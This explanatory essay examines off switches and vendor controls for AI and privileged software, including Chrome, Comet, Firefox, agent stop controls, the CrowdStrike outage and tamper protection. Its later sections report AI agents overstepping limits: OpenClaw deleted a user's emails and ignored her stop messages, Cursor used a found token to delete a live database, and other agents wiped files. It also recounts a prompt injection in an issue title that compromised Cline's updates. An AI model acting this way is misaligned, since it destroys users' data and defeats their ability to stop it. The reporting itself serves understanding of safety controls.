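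In October 2026, Microsoft made a related protection generally available, a containment system for agents described in *Microsoft Execution Containers*. A developer or an administrator lists the files and network addresses that an agent may use, and Windows enforces the list from outside the agent. A coding agent could then read a live website's configuration but not change it, even if the model selected that as the quickest way to finish its job. Microsoft's reasoning is that "an agent cannot be its own security authority". Developers and IT departments set the limits, however, so the system does not by itself give home users a new way to switch off AI.

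### Chrome's 4-gigabyte model

Early in May 2026, the computer scientist Alexander Hanff reported that Google's Chrome browser was downloading a file of about 4 GB without requesting permission. The file contains Gemini Nano, a language model small enough to run on a personal computer. Chrome uses it to power a writing assistant and detect scams. Hanff's evidence included a test on an untouched browser profile, so no one could have triggered the download by trying an AI feature.

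Engadget's *Chrome downloads a 4GB AI file without user consent, researcher alleges* reports finding the file on a Mac, in a folder that the operating system normally hides. The reporter deleted the folder, and the file returned several minutes later. Hanff had seen the file return after deletion on several Windows installations. The file appeared on the reporter's laptop shortly after a browser update, but a colleague's laptop did not have it.

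Hanff wrote that Chrome's AI model file would stay deleted only if the user changed Chrome's experimental flags, used tools meant for businesses, or uninstalled the browser. Google replied that since February 2026 it had been rolling out a setting that turns off and removes the model, after which Chrome "will no longer download or update" it. Engadget confirmed that the setting existed and noted that Hanff seemed to have missed it, but did not report testing whether Chrome downloaded the file again.

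If the setting works as Google describes, it is one of the better ways to switch off AI in a mainstream product, because one click disables the model, deletes it and prevents its return. If a user deletes the file by hand instead, Chrome restores it, because it can't distinguish a deliberate deletion from a fault. Users can look for the setting only if they know the model is there, however, and Chrome had never notified them. The scam detector also needs the model, so anyone who wants that protection has to keep the file.

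On his site, That Privacy Guy, Hanff demanded that Google ask for permission before installing the model, rather than just offer an opt-out. He also pointed out that Google had changed the setting's description, which used to say that Chrome could run AI models on the device "without sending your data to Google servers". The newer version omits those words. Hanff argued that there were only three plausible reasons: the promise had been false, it was about to become false, or Google's lawyers no longer wanted to defend it.

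The missing words are a fair reason to ask Google for an explanation, but they don't show that any data left anyone's computer. An editor may have shortened the text, and Google still told Engadget that same week that the model worked without sending data to the cloud. Hanff's argument for asking users first is stronger, and it doesn't depend on what happened to the data. Most people never open a browser's settings page, so they keep the default.

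Hanff made a similar complaint about Claude Desktop, Anthropic's app for personal computers, and the bridge that connects it to the user's browser. The bridge takes up almost no disk space, so users are even less likely to notice it than a 4-gigabyte file. It may deserve more attention, though, because a working connection to a browser can give an AI agent a route to websites where the user is already logged in, whereas a language model on a disk can do little until another program runs it. Users therefore need a way to revoke the connection.

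### Comet's hidden extensions

Comet, a browser that the AI search company Perplexity released in July 2025, includes an agent that can order groceries or work through an inbox. In November 2025, the browser-security firm SquareX reported that users could not disable two of Comet's built-in extensions. One carried out the agent's actions, and the other collected browser data and monitored the first. SquareX's *Comet's MCP API Allows AI Browsers to Execute Local Commands* stated that Comet installed both by default and left them out of the page where users manage extensions.

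SquareX was more alarmed by what the agent's extension could do. Browsers normally keep web pages and extensions away from the rest of the computer, but Comet had an interface, built on MCP, that let this extension run commands on the user's machine. Both extensions communicated only with Perplexity's web addresses. But SquareX warned that anyone who took over Perplexity's website or the agent's extension could use the interface to control Comet users' computers.

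SquareX demonstrated the danger by building a malicious extension that impersonated Comet's data-collecting extension. The fake inserted a script into a Perplexity page, and the page passed a command to the agent's extension, which then launched ransomware.

Perplexity rejected the research as "entirely false". In TechRadar's *Perplexity responds to Comet browser vulnerability claims*, its spokesperson, Jesse Dwyer, said that to reproduce the attack, a person would have to turn on developer mode and load malware into the browser by hand. He said the "hidden" interface was just how Comet ran local MCP tools, and that users had to consent to installing each tool and confirm each further command. Perplexity also complained that SquareX had reported the problem by sending a link to a document that the company could not open.

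SquareX and Perplexity disagree about whether Comet asked for permission. SquareX told SecurityWeek, in *SquareX and Perplexity Quarrel Over Alleged Comet Browser Vulnerability*, that Comet never asked its researchers, and that the ransomware ran as soon as they reopened the browser. The two accounts could both be true if Comet asks for permission during normal set-up but not for commands that seem to come from its own extension. Neither company's public statements show whether it works this way.

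Perplexity has a good point about the likelihood of an attack. Someone who can persuade a user to load malware by hand has easier ways to harm her, and Perplexity knew of no attacks on Comet users. SquareX admitted that the demonstration needed the user's help, but said its purpose was to show how much power the interface had. It added that an attacker who broke into Perplexity's systems would need less help from the user. SquareX sells protection for browsers, so it benefits when people worry about them.

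After the report, Perplexity changed the browser. SquareX noticed that its demonstration no longer worked and instead produced the message "Local MCP is not enabled". SquareX called this a silent update and said three outside researchers had reproduced the attack beforehand. Perplexity told SecurityWeek that it had taken some measures out of caution, but still described the research as fake.

Perplexity does not deny in either news report that the extensions were hidden or that users could not disable them. This matters even if SquareX's attack was far-fetched. The attack ran through the agent's extension, so someone who used Comet only to read the news could have blocked it by disabling that extension, if Comet had allowed it. Instead, she had to wait for Perplexity to act. A vendor's switch has the advantage that the company can make the change for all its users at once, but Perplexity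 acted only after outsiders had published the problem.

### One switch or many

Firefox is the clearest example of a single switch for AI. In December 2025, Chipp.in reported that Mozilla, the browser's developer, had promised to make AI in Firefox completely optional and include a kill switch. Mozilla added the switch in February 2026 with Firefox 148, as a setting on a page of AI controls. It blocks the browser's AI features, including those that Mozilla adds later. People who want some of them can manage translation, link previews, the chatbot sidebar and others separately.

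The most valuable part of Firefox's switch is that it also covers future AI features. Someone who turns off AI features one by one will find new ones running after an update. With the switch, they set their preference once, though they still have to trust Mozilla to apply it and to decide honestly what counts as AI.

Apple also lets users turn off all of Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, with one setting. It kept that setting when it began turning the features on by default in January 2025. The setting doesn't affect AI in other companies' apps.

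Android's controls are more scattered. In July 2025, Google allowed its Gemini assistant to work with the phone, messaging and WhatsApp apps even for people who had turned off Gemini Apps Activity, the setting that keeps a history of their conversations. Many of them probably thought they had already refused this access, but to keep Gemini out of those apps, they had to disconnect them on a different page. Although each setting worked as labelled, a reasonable person could easily have misjudged what they allowed together.

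A single switch can turn off too much, especially if it disables a scam detector along with a writing assistant. Firefox deals with this by offering both a general setting and individual ones. Windows and Android offer many individual settings, but their users mostly lack a general one.

### Can people stop an agent partway through?

Users of an AI agent need a way to stop it mid-task, whether or not they can uninstall it. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for such controls in 30 widely used agents for *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a broader survey of what developers disclose. These were 12 chat assistants with tools, 5 agents that operate browsers or devices, and 13 platforms on which businesses build agents.

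The paper found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents. It found none for four others, although they could act autonomously: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. The remaining six were in neither group.

These numbers describe documentation as of December 31, 2025, and are weak evidence of how well the controls work. The researchers read public material and explored some products' interfaces, but ran no experiments on the agents' behaviour. They gave the developers four weeks to correct their entries, and only 4 of the 30 sent substantive comments. One of the four products without a documented stop may therefore have a stop button that its maker never described. The survey may also have counted stops that don't work, because documents alone would not have exposed the false stop that Li and colleagues found.

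The AI Agent Index's entry for *Comet* records that a user can pause or stop the agent at any time, but Staufer and colleagues also list Comet among the agents that users cannot easily steer until they finish. The most likely explanation is that users can end a task but can't correct it. For example, if the agent put the wrong item in a shopping basket, the user could abandon the purchase but couldn't tell the agent to swap the item and carry on. People may hesitate to stop an agent if they would lose all the work it has done so far.

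A stop button is also little use if nobody is watching. On several business platforms, a new email or a change in a database can start an agent with no person involved. HubSpot Breeze requires approval for actions by default, but agents that start automatically can run in the background without approval. For 12 of the 30 products, the researchers found no way to monitor usage, or only a notice when usage reached a limit. An administrator may not learn that an agent is faulty until a customer complains, after the agent has already acted.

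Some business platforms let administrators stop all their agents or withdraw a whole deployment, but not stop a single agent. Suppose a company has forty agents, and the one that answers refund requests starts approving every claim. To stop it, the administrator would also have to halt the agents that send invoices and schedule deliveries. She might well spend an hour confirming the fault first, while the refunds continued.

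## When a privileged component fails, how much damage can an off switch prevent?

An off switch prevents only the damage that has not happened yet. If a faulty agent approves one bad refund a minute, stopping it an hour sooner prevents sixty of them. But if it deletes the company's customer records with one command, they may all be gone before anyone notices. When a deeply privileged CrowdStrike component failed in July 2024, the affected computers crashed instantly, and their owners kept losing money for as long as the machines stayed down.

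### The file that crashed 8.5 million computers

CrowdStrike's security product, Falcon, watches business computers for signs of attack. The software on each computer, called the sensor, includes a kernel driver on Windows that loads early in start-up to catch malware that runs before ordinary programs do. The sensor also contains AI models for detecting attacks, but they did not cause the outage. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the outage to a separate set of detection rules, which engineers write and the company sends out between sensor releases.

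These rules are data, not code, so CrowdStrike can respond to a new kind of attack without changing the driver. A part of the sensor called the interpreter reads the rules and compares them with what is happening on the computer.

In February 2024, CrowdStrike released a version of the sensor that could handle a new type of rule for attacks that abuse named pipes, which Windows programs use to exchange data. The definition of this type listed 21 fields, but the sensor gave the interpreter only 20 values to compare with them. The mismatch did no harm for almost five months because every rule of this type had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches any value, so the interpreter never looked for one. CrowdStrike's test rules had the same wildcard.

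On July 19, CrowdStrike sent out two more rules, one of which required a particular value in the 21st field. The company's checking program approved that rule because it was designed on the assumption that the sensor supplied 21 values. The next time Windows reported activity on a named pipe, the interpreter tried to read the 21st value, ran past the end of the list, and used what was there as a memory address, which was invalid. An ordinary program with this bug would have crashed alone, but the interpreter was running in the kernel, so Windows crashed.

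Restarting did not help because the faulty file was on the disk, and the driver loaded it again during start-up. Channel Dive reported that computers restarted over and over or ended up in recovery mode.

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that the update had affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than one percent of all Windows machines. Many of them belonged to organisations that run critical services, including airlines, banks, hospitals and emergency services. Channel Dive put the losses of Fortune 500 companies alone at more than $5 billion.

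Customers had little chance to protect themselves in advance. They could stay one or two versions behind on the sensor, but that option did not cover the rules. The mismatch had been in the sensor since February, so companies running a slightly older version probably received the faulty file too.

CrowdStrike has since added a check that stops the interpreter from reading past the end of the list. It also now releases rules in stages and lets customers choose when and where to install them. A hospital can install new rules on a few office PCs before installing them in its emergency department. For this kind of failure, that control is more useful than an off switch. A hospital that had turned Falcon off beforehand would have avoided the crash, but it would also have gone without Falcon's protection for as long as it was off.

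### Repairing the machines by hand

Withdrawing the file protected computers that had been off or disconnected during the 78 minutes. It did much less for those that had already crashed, because most could not stay on long enough to download a corrected version. A few downloaded it after several restarts.

For the rest, somebody usually had to go to the machine. The standard repair was to start Windows in safe mode, which loads a minimal set of drivers that excludes CrowdStrike's, or to start Windows' small, separate recovery system. The technician then deleted the faulty file and restarted normally. The repair depended on keeping the component from loading, so safe mode served as a local off switch. The owner needed it for only a few minutes, because Falcon could run again once the file was gone.

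Disk encryption made this switch harder to reach. Many companies encrypt their laptops with BitLocker, which is part of Windows. The PC normally unlocks its own disk when it starts, but someone who enters through the recovery system typically has to type a 48-digit recovery key. This requirement is sensible because it keeps thieves from using the recovery system to change system files. During the outage, though, a technician with a hundred crashed laptops might need a hundred keys. If the company kept its keys on a Windows server that ran Falcon, the server might be down too. TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers* covered one attempt to get around the problem. Microsoft published repair scripts and assigned hundreds of engineers to help customers.

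By July 29, about 99% of Windows sensors were online compared with before the update, and CrowdStrike noted that the number normally varies by about 1% from week to week. The percentage counts all Windows sensors, including those that never crashed, so a good many machines could still have been broken. Even by CrowdStrike's figures, it took a little over an hour to withdraw the file but up to ten days to bring nearly all sensors back online.

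### What Microsoft changed

Microsoft has since worked on moving security software out of the kernel and on remotely repairing PCs that will not start.

In June 2025, Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) announced a private preview of a platform that would let antivirus products run as ordinary programs. The platform became generally available on Windows 11 on November 17, 2026. Microsoft's *What's next* explains that Windows itself now monitors activity such as file changes and new processes from the kernel, then notifies the security product, which can block activity it classifies as dangerous. If the product or one of its rules causes trouble during start-up, Windows has recovery mechanisms intended to restore the system. Under this design, an error like CrowdStrike's would probably have crashed Falcon but left Windows running.

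Few customers have this protection yet. Bitdefender and Sophos planned to ship their first products for the platform by the end of 2026, and CrowdStrike plans to support it in Falcon in the first quarter of 2027. The platform offers an alternative to kernel drivers but does not ban them. CrowdStrike's Alex Ionescu said it would "augment the kernel-level protection" that Falcon customers already have, which suggests the driver will stay.

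Security companies have reasons to leave the kernel slowly. Before the platform's release, the Windows expert Pavel Yosifovich told the news site Cybersecurity Dive that a kernel driver can inspect a new process and end it before it does anything, while an ordinary program is notified only after the process starts. Short-lived malware could finish its work before that notification arrives. Microsoft's new blocking functions address at least part of this problem. Yosifovich also warned that software outside the kernel is slower when it calls on Windows, and it will take experience with real products to show how much that matters.

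Microsoft now requires the security companies in its partner programme to follow stricter testing and incident-response procedures, and it calls for gradual updates. It has also added Quick Machine Recovery, which detects widespread start-up failures and downloads a targeted repair through Windows Update. If this feature had existed in July 2024, crashed PCs could have received a repair without depending on Falcon to fetch it. But according to Microsoft's description from late 2025, the feature is off by default on the Pro and Enterprise editions, so companies using those editions would have had to enable it beforehand.

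Microsoft's *Recovery Remote Management Overview*, last updated in September 2026, describes another tool that lets a company's IT staff repair a PC that can't start by connecting remotely to its recovery system. It works only if the PC still has a network connection and can prove its identity to the management service. If it doesn't work, the fallback is still a technician with physical access to the PC.

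### How much does stopping sooner save?

A simple model separates the loss that a switch can prevent from the loss it cannot:

**loss = machines affected × (irreversible loss per machine + loss per minute × minutes until stopped)**

Suppose a faulty component hits 10,000 machines, immediately causing $50 of irreversible damage to each, plus $2 of lost work for every minute the fault continues. These numbers are hypothetical. If someone stops the fault after 5 minutes, the loss is 10,000 × ($50 + $10), or $600,000. After 78 minutes, it is 10,000 × ($50 + $156), or $2.06 million. Stopping it at 5 minutes instead of 78 saves $1.46 million, but even an instant stop would leave a loss of $500,000.

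| Illustrative case | Machines | Immediate loss per machine | Loss per minute | Minutes | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Slow fault, early stop | 10,000 | $50 | $2 | 5 | $600,000 |
| Slow fault, late stop | 10,000 | $50 | $2 | 78 | $2.06 million |
| Slow fault, machines down for a day | 10,000 | $50 | $2 | 1,440 | $29.3 million |
| Slow fault, update sent to 1% of machines | 100 | $50 | $2 | 78 | $20,600 |
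| Fast deletion, early stop | 10,000 | $200 | $0 | 5 | $2 million |
| Fast deletion, late stop | 10,000 | $200 | $0 | 78 | $2 million |

In the fast deletion, the component destroys $200 worth of files on each machine in ten seconds and then does nothing more. Pressing the switch saves nothing, whether someone does it five minutes later or 78 minutes later. To reduce this loss, the owner needs a way to prevent the deletion, such as a limit on what the component may delete, or a way to reverse it, such as a backup.

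CrowdStrike stopped sending the bad file after 78 minutes, but a crashed computer kept costing its owner money until someone repaired it. If the repair takes a day, the illustrative loss rises to $29.3 million, so a vendor that reports only how quickly it withdrew an update leaves out most of the cost. The real figures are consistent with this. The $5 billion in Fortune 500 losses averages almost $590 across all 8.5 million machines, without counting any other organisation's losses.

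The loss in the table is smallest when the vendor sends the update to 1% of the machines and notices the fault before going further. Even with the late stop, it is only $20,600. Limiting the update to a hundredth of the machines reduces the loss far more here than pressing the switch 73 minutes sooner.

The model leaves out the losses that switching off a component can cause, for example if it sends invoices or blocks malware. In the model, every minute of a failure also does the same damage, but an airline may easily absorb a ten-minute fault and start cancelling flights after an hour.

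### Agents that people tried to stop

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directed AI alignment work at Meta's superintelligence lab, found that she could not use her phone to stop OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent she was running on a Mac mini at home. This account is based on her own posts and screenshots, which Willison (2026) reproduced and Krebs on Security (2026) also reported.

Yue had asked OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to". The same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it filled the model's context window, the limited amount of text that a model can work with at once. OpenClaw then compressed the earlier part of the session, a step known as compaction. Yue's instruction was lost, and the agent began deleting emails.

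A screenshot from a Meta AI director shows that she asked her agent what it was doing at 6:00 p.m. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, told it to stop and not do anything at 6:02, and wrote "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept running commands to delete old mail. "I had to RUN to my Mac mini like I was defusing a bomb," she wrote. International Business Times UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reported that she later told the agent she could not stop it until she "killed all the processes on the host".

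According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, other users told Yue that OpenClaw had a built-in stop command, a plain "stop". Her messages contained other words, so the program apparently passed them to the model as conversation. Within days, the release notes from OpenClaw (2026) listed "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" among new phrases that would halt the agent, along with equivalents in several other languages.

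This helps, but the program still accepts such a phrase only when it stands alone. A frightened user who types "Stop, those are my tax records" would presumably just send the model another message. The matching is strict because people also use "stop" in ordinary requests. A button that ends the process would avoid the problem, because the user wouldn't have to guess which words count.

The agent reported that it had trashed and archived hundreds of emails (The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*). Yue could probably recover most of them, because the agent was working through a Gmail account and Gmail normally keeps trashed messages for 30 days. But the deletion went on for minutes, which makes it a loss that grows with time in the model's terms, and a working remote stop at 6:01 would have prevented part of it.

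On April 24, 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. It used a single command and finished before anyone could react. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reported that the agent had been doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing.

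Abdelwahab, writing for the company's cloud provider, Railway, explained in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the agent had found an access token on the user's machine. The token gave access to everything in the customer's Railway account, much more than the task required. The agent used it to send a deletion request, which Railway's system carried out at once. A person who deleted the same database through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo it, but the agent's route had no such delay.

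PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, first reported that the backups had gone too. Railway said the deletion had only made them look unavailable, and it recovered all the data from its own copies. The incident still caused a 30-hour outage, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Stopping Cursor after the deletion would not have shortened the outage. A narrower token would have prevented the deletion, and an immediate undo would have ended the outage almost as soon as someone noticed it. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the route the agent used.

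In September 2026, TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* covered an allegation that Claude Code had wiped out a developer's work. If the agent deleted files at a steady rate, stopping it after 30 seconds would have saved about 34,000 of them. A developer who was watching the screen and knew which key to press could have done that, but one who had stepped away could not. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that nobody was watching, which reportedly erased months of editing from a production server.

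### Why identical machines fail together

Yue's agent failed alone, although many other people were running the same software. The size of her inbox triggered the fault, and other users would reach that limit on different days, or never. CrowdStrike's mismatch had also been on its customers' computers for months without causing harm. It caused a disaster when the company sent every computer the same trigger at about the same time. Engineers call it *correlated failure* when machines that share a flaw and a trigger fail together. Having thousands of such machines gives no protection, because the trigger affects them all.

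How long each machine stays broken depends largely on how many fail at once. Suppose, again only for illustration, that a company has 10,000 laptops and each breaks down at random once every three years. About nine fail on an average day, and a small support team can handle them. If all 10,000 fail in the same hour and each needs 15 minutes of a technician's time, the repairs take 2,500 hours of work. Twenty technicians working eight-hour days would need more than three weeks, counting weekends, to finish, and their own laptops may be among those that failed. Each minute of downtime does as much damage per laptop as before, but most of the laptops are down for much longer.

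Using a variety of systems limits this kind of failure. CrowdStrike's Mac and Linux customers were not affected, so a hospital with some systems on Linux could keep those running. AI components may be harder to diversify, because products that look different can depend on the same model on the same company's servers. A bad change to that model could reach all of them at once. The vendor could also reverse the change for everyone at once, but this would end the harm only if it stopped when the model did.

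A vendor's remote switch is the fastest way to protect machines that still work. But it can reach a broken machine only if that machine can start, connect to the network and process the vendor's message, and the fault may have disabled any of these functions. A local switch does not depend on the vendor's servers. In the CrowdStrike outage, technicians at the keyboard fixed machines that the vendor's correction had failed to reach. Yue also succeeded at the keyboard after her messages from the phone had no effect.

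The local switch must also work without the part that has failed. A setting inside Windows is useless on a PC that cannot start Windows, which is why safe mode mattered so much in 2024. Somebody also has to know there is something to switch off. In early 2026, according to Krebs on Security, an attacker hid an instruction in the title of a problem report that an AI agent was reading for the makers of Cline, a coding assistant. The attacker then used further weaknesses to get a malicious package into an official Cline update. The update installed OpenClaw, with full system access, on thousands of computers whose owners had not asked for it. Withdrawing the update would protect people who had not yet installed it, but the others had to find OpenClaw on their machines before they could remove it.

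## Why do vendors say some components must stay on?

Vendors usually give four main reasons why a particular component has to keep running: malware could use the off switch too, other features depend on the component, it protects people besides its user, and it would miss security updates while it was off. All four are good reasons to keep some software on, but they apply much better to antivirus software than to a writing assistant.

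### Malware can press the switch too

If a user can change a setting, malware running in her account often can too, because the computer identifies the account a request comes from, not who made it. *Nowhere, man* (2026), a review of 661 incidents that the security company Sophos handled in the year to October 2025, traced about two-thirds of them to compromised identity, such as stolen or guessed passwords. An intruder who logs in with a working password can change the account's settings as well as open its files.

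A deceived user is harder to protect, because the request to switch off the component really does come from her. For example, a caller who pretends to be from her bank can talk her through turning off her antivirus.

Criminals who use ransomware to encrypt a victim's files and demand payment try to disable the victim's security software first. Many businesses run *endpoint detection and response* (EDR) software, such as CrowdStrike's Falcon. Ransomware has to change many files quickly, which makes the encryption very hard to hide from EDR, according to a researcher cited by MS-ISAC (2026), a cybersecurity centre for US state and local governments. Help Net Security's *EDR killers are now standard equipment in ransomware attacks* (2026) reported that the security firm ESET had tracked nearly 90 tools in active use for disabling EDR. By the summer, the practice had become standard among leading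 ransomware groups, according to a Halcyon study covered in Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Groups Increasingly Deploy EDR Kill Techniques* (2026).

These figures don't show what share of attacks begin this way. ESET counted tools, not attacks. Both companies also sell protection against ransomware, as does Cisco, whose Talos research group said in 2024 that attackers were disabling security software "at an alarming rate". But these competing firms agree on the pattern, and attackers have an obvious motive to disable security software.

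Vendors usually defend this as *tamper protection*, a design that prevents software, and sometimes the user, from turning a security component off. Tamper protection is on by default in Microsoft Defender, the antivirus built into Windows, where it locks settings including those for scanning files, monitoring behaviour and downloading information about new threats. Microsoft's *Prevent changes to security settings with Tamper Protection* explains that on a home PC, an administrator can still change these settings in the Windows Security app, but other apps can't. A malicious program should therefore fail to change them even if it runs in the administrator's account.

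The business version of Defender is stricter. According to Microsoft's *Protect security settings with tamper protection*, the organisation's security team controls tamper protection, and employees can't change the setting. The team receives an alert when something tries to alter a locked setting, since tampering often means that a larger attack is under way. If the team needs to make a change that tamper protection blocks, it can put the device into troubleshooting mode, which temporarily suspends the protection and then restores the locked settings.

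Tamper protection is a good defense against malware, but it works by checking who is trying to change a setting, so a home administrator can still turn off the antivirus's real-time protection, although Windows turns it back on after a while. The same administrator has no official switch for the AI agent in the Settings app. If Microsoft can build a reasonably safe off switch for its antivirus, which criminals badly want to disable, it can build one for an agent that they have little reason to disable.

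Denying the owner an off switch also protects her less than it seems to. The attackers Help Net Security describes gain high privileges first and then bring their own tools, so they don't depend on the settings page. Removing the switch from that page would stop the owner but make little difference to these attackers. It would do more against a caller who pretends to be from the bank, since he needs something for the user to click. A password, a delay or a control that works only for someone physically at the machine would also help against him, while still letting the owner turn the component off.

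Attackers may be more interested in turning an assistant on than off. Microsoft (2026) warned in its annual *Digital Defense Report* that attackers already exploit AI to run malicious commands and steal data. An intruder who finds a disabled assistant that still has access to the owner's email has good reason to enable it. Vendors should therefore protect the "off" setting from tampering at least as carefully as the "on" setting. Windows already provides some of this protection by allowing only administrators to enable its agent workspace.

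### What breaks when someone removes the AI?

Operating systems share code between features, so deleting one feature can damage another. In a notice to administrators, Microsoft (2025) explained how to repair PCs on which the Start menu and File Explorer, the program for browsing files, failed to start or closed unexpectedly. Both rely on shared packages of interface code, which Windows did not register properly after some Microsoft updates. If Microsoft can break these dependencies by accident, an owner who deletes files by hand certainly can.

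RemoveWindowsAI, a free script, has caused this kind of trouble. According to *Remove Windows Ai*, by its developer zoicware, the script deletes AI packages, including some that Windows marks as "Nonremovable", and installs its own package to keep them from coming back. It can also create a scheduled task that checks for new AI features after each Windows update and deletes them. *Automatically Remove AI Features From Windows 11* (Posch, 2025) points out that such a script is hard to keep up to date because Windows changes so often.

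In October 2026, File Explorer reverted to an older, Windows 10-style look on some PCs that had used the script. ソフトアンテナ's *便利ツールの落とし穴*, relaying a Neowin report, attributed this to a scheduled task left by an earlier installation. After a Windows update, the task applied its old deletion rules to the new system and apparently deleted parts of the interface along with the AI. The modern File Explorer returned after the user who reported the fault disabled the task, re-enabled the newer interface in the registry (the database where Windows keeps its settings), restarted, and installed a further update with the task still disabled.

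The repair did not require the user to turn Copilot or Recall back on, which suggests that File Explorer did not need them. An out-of-date list of files to delete caused the damage. But this is one user's report, and the further update may have restored some AI packages without the user noticing, so it doesn't prove that File Explorer works without any of them.

An earlier fault gives a cleaner test of whether a component must stay on. Notebookcheck's *Removing Windows Recall breaks File Explorer in latest 24H2 update* reported that disabling the snapshot feature Recall also disabled the modern File Explorer. It was unclear at the time whether Microsoft intended this. In *Recall and Copilot will break file explorer if disabled in 24h2*, a forum discussion started by the user hioolpu, another user traced the problem to a bug. Disabling Recall sometimes stopped Windows from installing a different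 package that File Explorer needed. Users could fix this by turning Recall on, restarting, turning it off again and restarting once more. The modern File Explorer then worked with Recall off, so it did not need Recall. The explanation comes from volunteers, not from Microsoft, but anyone with an affected PC could repeat the test.

The Settings app evidently works without its AI agent, since Microsoft lets Enterprise and Education administrators disable the agent. An October 2026 notice, *Policy-based app removal now supports multi-session environments in Windows 11*, describes how administrators of the same two editions can remove some of the apps that come with Windows. Withholding the agent's switch from home users therefore looks more like a decision about which features to sell to which customers than a technical limit.

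Some systems do depend on a particular component, as an Intel PC needs its Management Engine to start. But a dependency is mainly a reason not to delete a component, and owners can often get what they want by disabling it. A vendor can leave shared files on the disk and still keep the AI from running. If this would break a feature, the vendor can say which one, as the appeals court expected Microsoft to do when the company defended its browser, and the owner can decide whether to accept the loss.

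Without an official switch, people also take risks to get an unofficial one. Zoicware warns that some antivirus products flag the script as malicious, and tells users to disable the antivirus temporarily or exempt the script from its checks. The alarm may well be false, as zoicware says, but a malicious imitation could come with the same instructions. The user then runs code from the internet with administrator rights. The script can also remove more than the user intended. Its list of things to disable includes Voice Access, which some disabled people rely on to control a PC by speaking.

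### Protecting other people

Vendors can fairly say that a badly protected computer can harm people other than its owner. Criminals use hijacked PCs to send spam and attack other networks, and someone who takes over a person's email account can write to all her friends in her name. Google, for instance, defends the Gemini Nano model in Chrome partly on the grounds that it helps detect scams.

Online games have dealt with this problem for years. In Valorant, Riot Games' five-against-five shooter, one cheat can spoil the match for the other nine players. Riot's anti-cheat program, Vanguard, includes a kernel driver that loads when the PC starts, so that cheating software can't load first and hide. This gives the game a lot of power over the computer, but players can turn Vanguard off or uninstall it whenever they like, provided they accept that they can't play Valorant without it. The other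 players have a legitimate interest in what someone's computer does only during the match.

Someone other than the child needs to control child-safety software, because an abuser may persuade the child to turn it off. Apple's Communication Safety, which runs on the device, looks for nudity in photos that a child sends or receives, blurs any it detects and shows a warning. Parents control the setting. Similarly, a bank that must keep records of its traders' messages can't let the traders switch off the recording. The bank owns the computers, so it can enforce this without the vendor overruling anyone.

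These reasons sometimes justify preventing the person using a computer from switching a component off, but they don't justify preventing its owner from doing so. A hijacked home PC is a harder case because there is no match to exclude it from, but other people can still protect themselves. An internet provider can cut off a machine that is attacking others, and many employers refuse to let a laptop onto their network if its antivirus is off.

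Such conditions can go too far. If an owner could not reach her bank, her employer or the tax office without a certain assistant running, she could not realistically switch it off. A service should therefore require only the components that protect the activity in question. A bank could reasonably require an up-to-date browser, but it would struggle to justify requiring a writing assistant.

### Updates for software that is off

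A component that has been off for a year may have missed a year of security fixes, so turning it back on can be dangerous. This is why HP advises owners who disable Intel's Management Engine to re-enable it from time to time for firmware updates.

Attackers do still use old flaws. In 52 of its cases, Sophos could confirm which software flaw the attackers had used. The median attack came 322 days after the vendor's warning or fix, and some of the flaws dated back to 2008. About two-thirds of the 52 cases involved a single flaw in SonicWall's firewalls, which protect the edge of a company's network and normally run all the time. These figures are good evidence that unpatched software is dangerous, but they don't show that attackers broke in through software someone had turned off and on again.

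Attackers usually can't reach most of a component's flaws while it is off, so disabling it tends to make the machine safer. The exception is a component that an intruder can start without the owner's help, as was possible with Intel's remote-management software on some PCs in 2017.

Vendors can also solve most of the problem themselves. An updater can replace a disabled component's files without running it, much as a phone updates apps that its owner hasn't opened for months. Or the component can check for updates when someone turns it back on, and install them before doing anything else. A component that the owner has removed completely doesn't need updates.

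Forcing components on can even leave computers with fewer patches. If every few months an update brings back an assistant that a user has removed, she may eventually block all updates and miss the fixes for Windows, her browser and everything else. A vendor that wants people to install security updates should make sure those updates don't turn components back on.

### What vendors gain from defaults

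Vendors also have a commercial reason to keep components on, because most people keep the defaults. Google paid Apple about $20 billion in 2022, largely to be the default search engine in the Safari browser, according to court documents in the US government's case over Google's search monopoly. An assistant that comes switched on will likewise reach many people who would never have installed one. Some of them will become paying subscribers, and all of them add to the usage figures the vendor shows investors. Depending on the settings, the vendor may also receive their data.

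OneDrive, Microsoft's online storage service, shows how a helpful default can also serve the vendor. Backing up files to OneDrive protects people whose disks fail. It also uses up users' free storage, and Microsoft then offers to sell them more. *Windows 11 is dropping its worst OneDrive dark pattern* (Parmar, 2026) reports that in August 2026, after years of complaints, Microsoft decided to let Windows 11 users opt out of the backup completely. OneDrive backup isn't AI, but the change suggests that Microsoft could have offered a full opt-out much earlier.

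A vendor's security argument can be right even when the vendor profits from it. CrowdStrike earns its money from Falcon, for example, and hospitals do need protection from ransomware. But a vendor with a good argument for keeping its antivirus on also has a financial reason to extend that argument to an AI assistant, so outsiders should check whether it holds for the assistant too.

### Turning off an agent, or turning off its monitor

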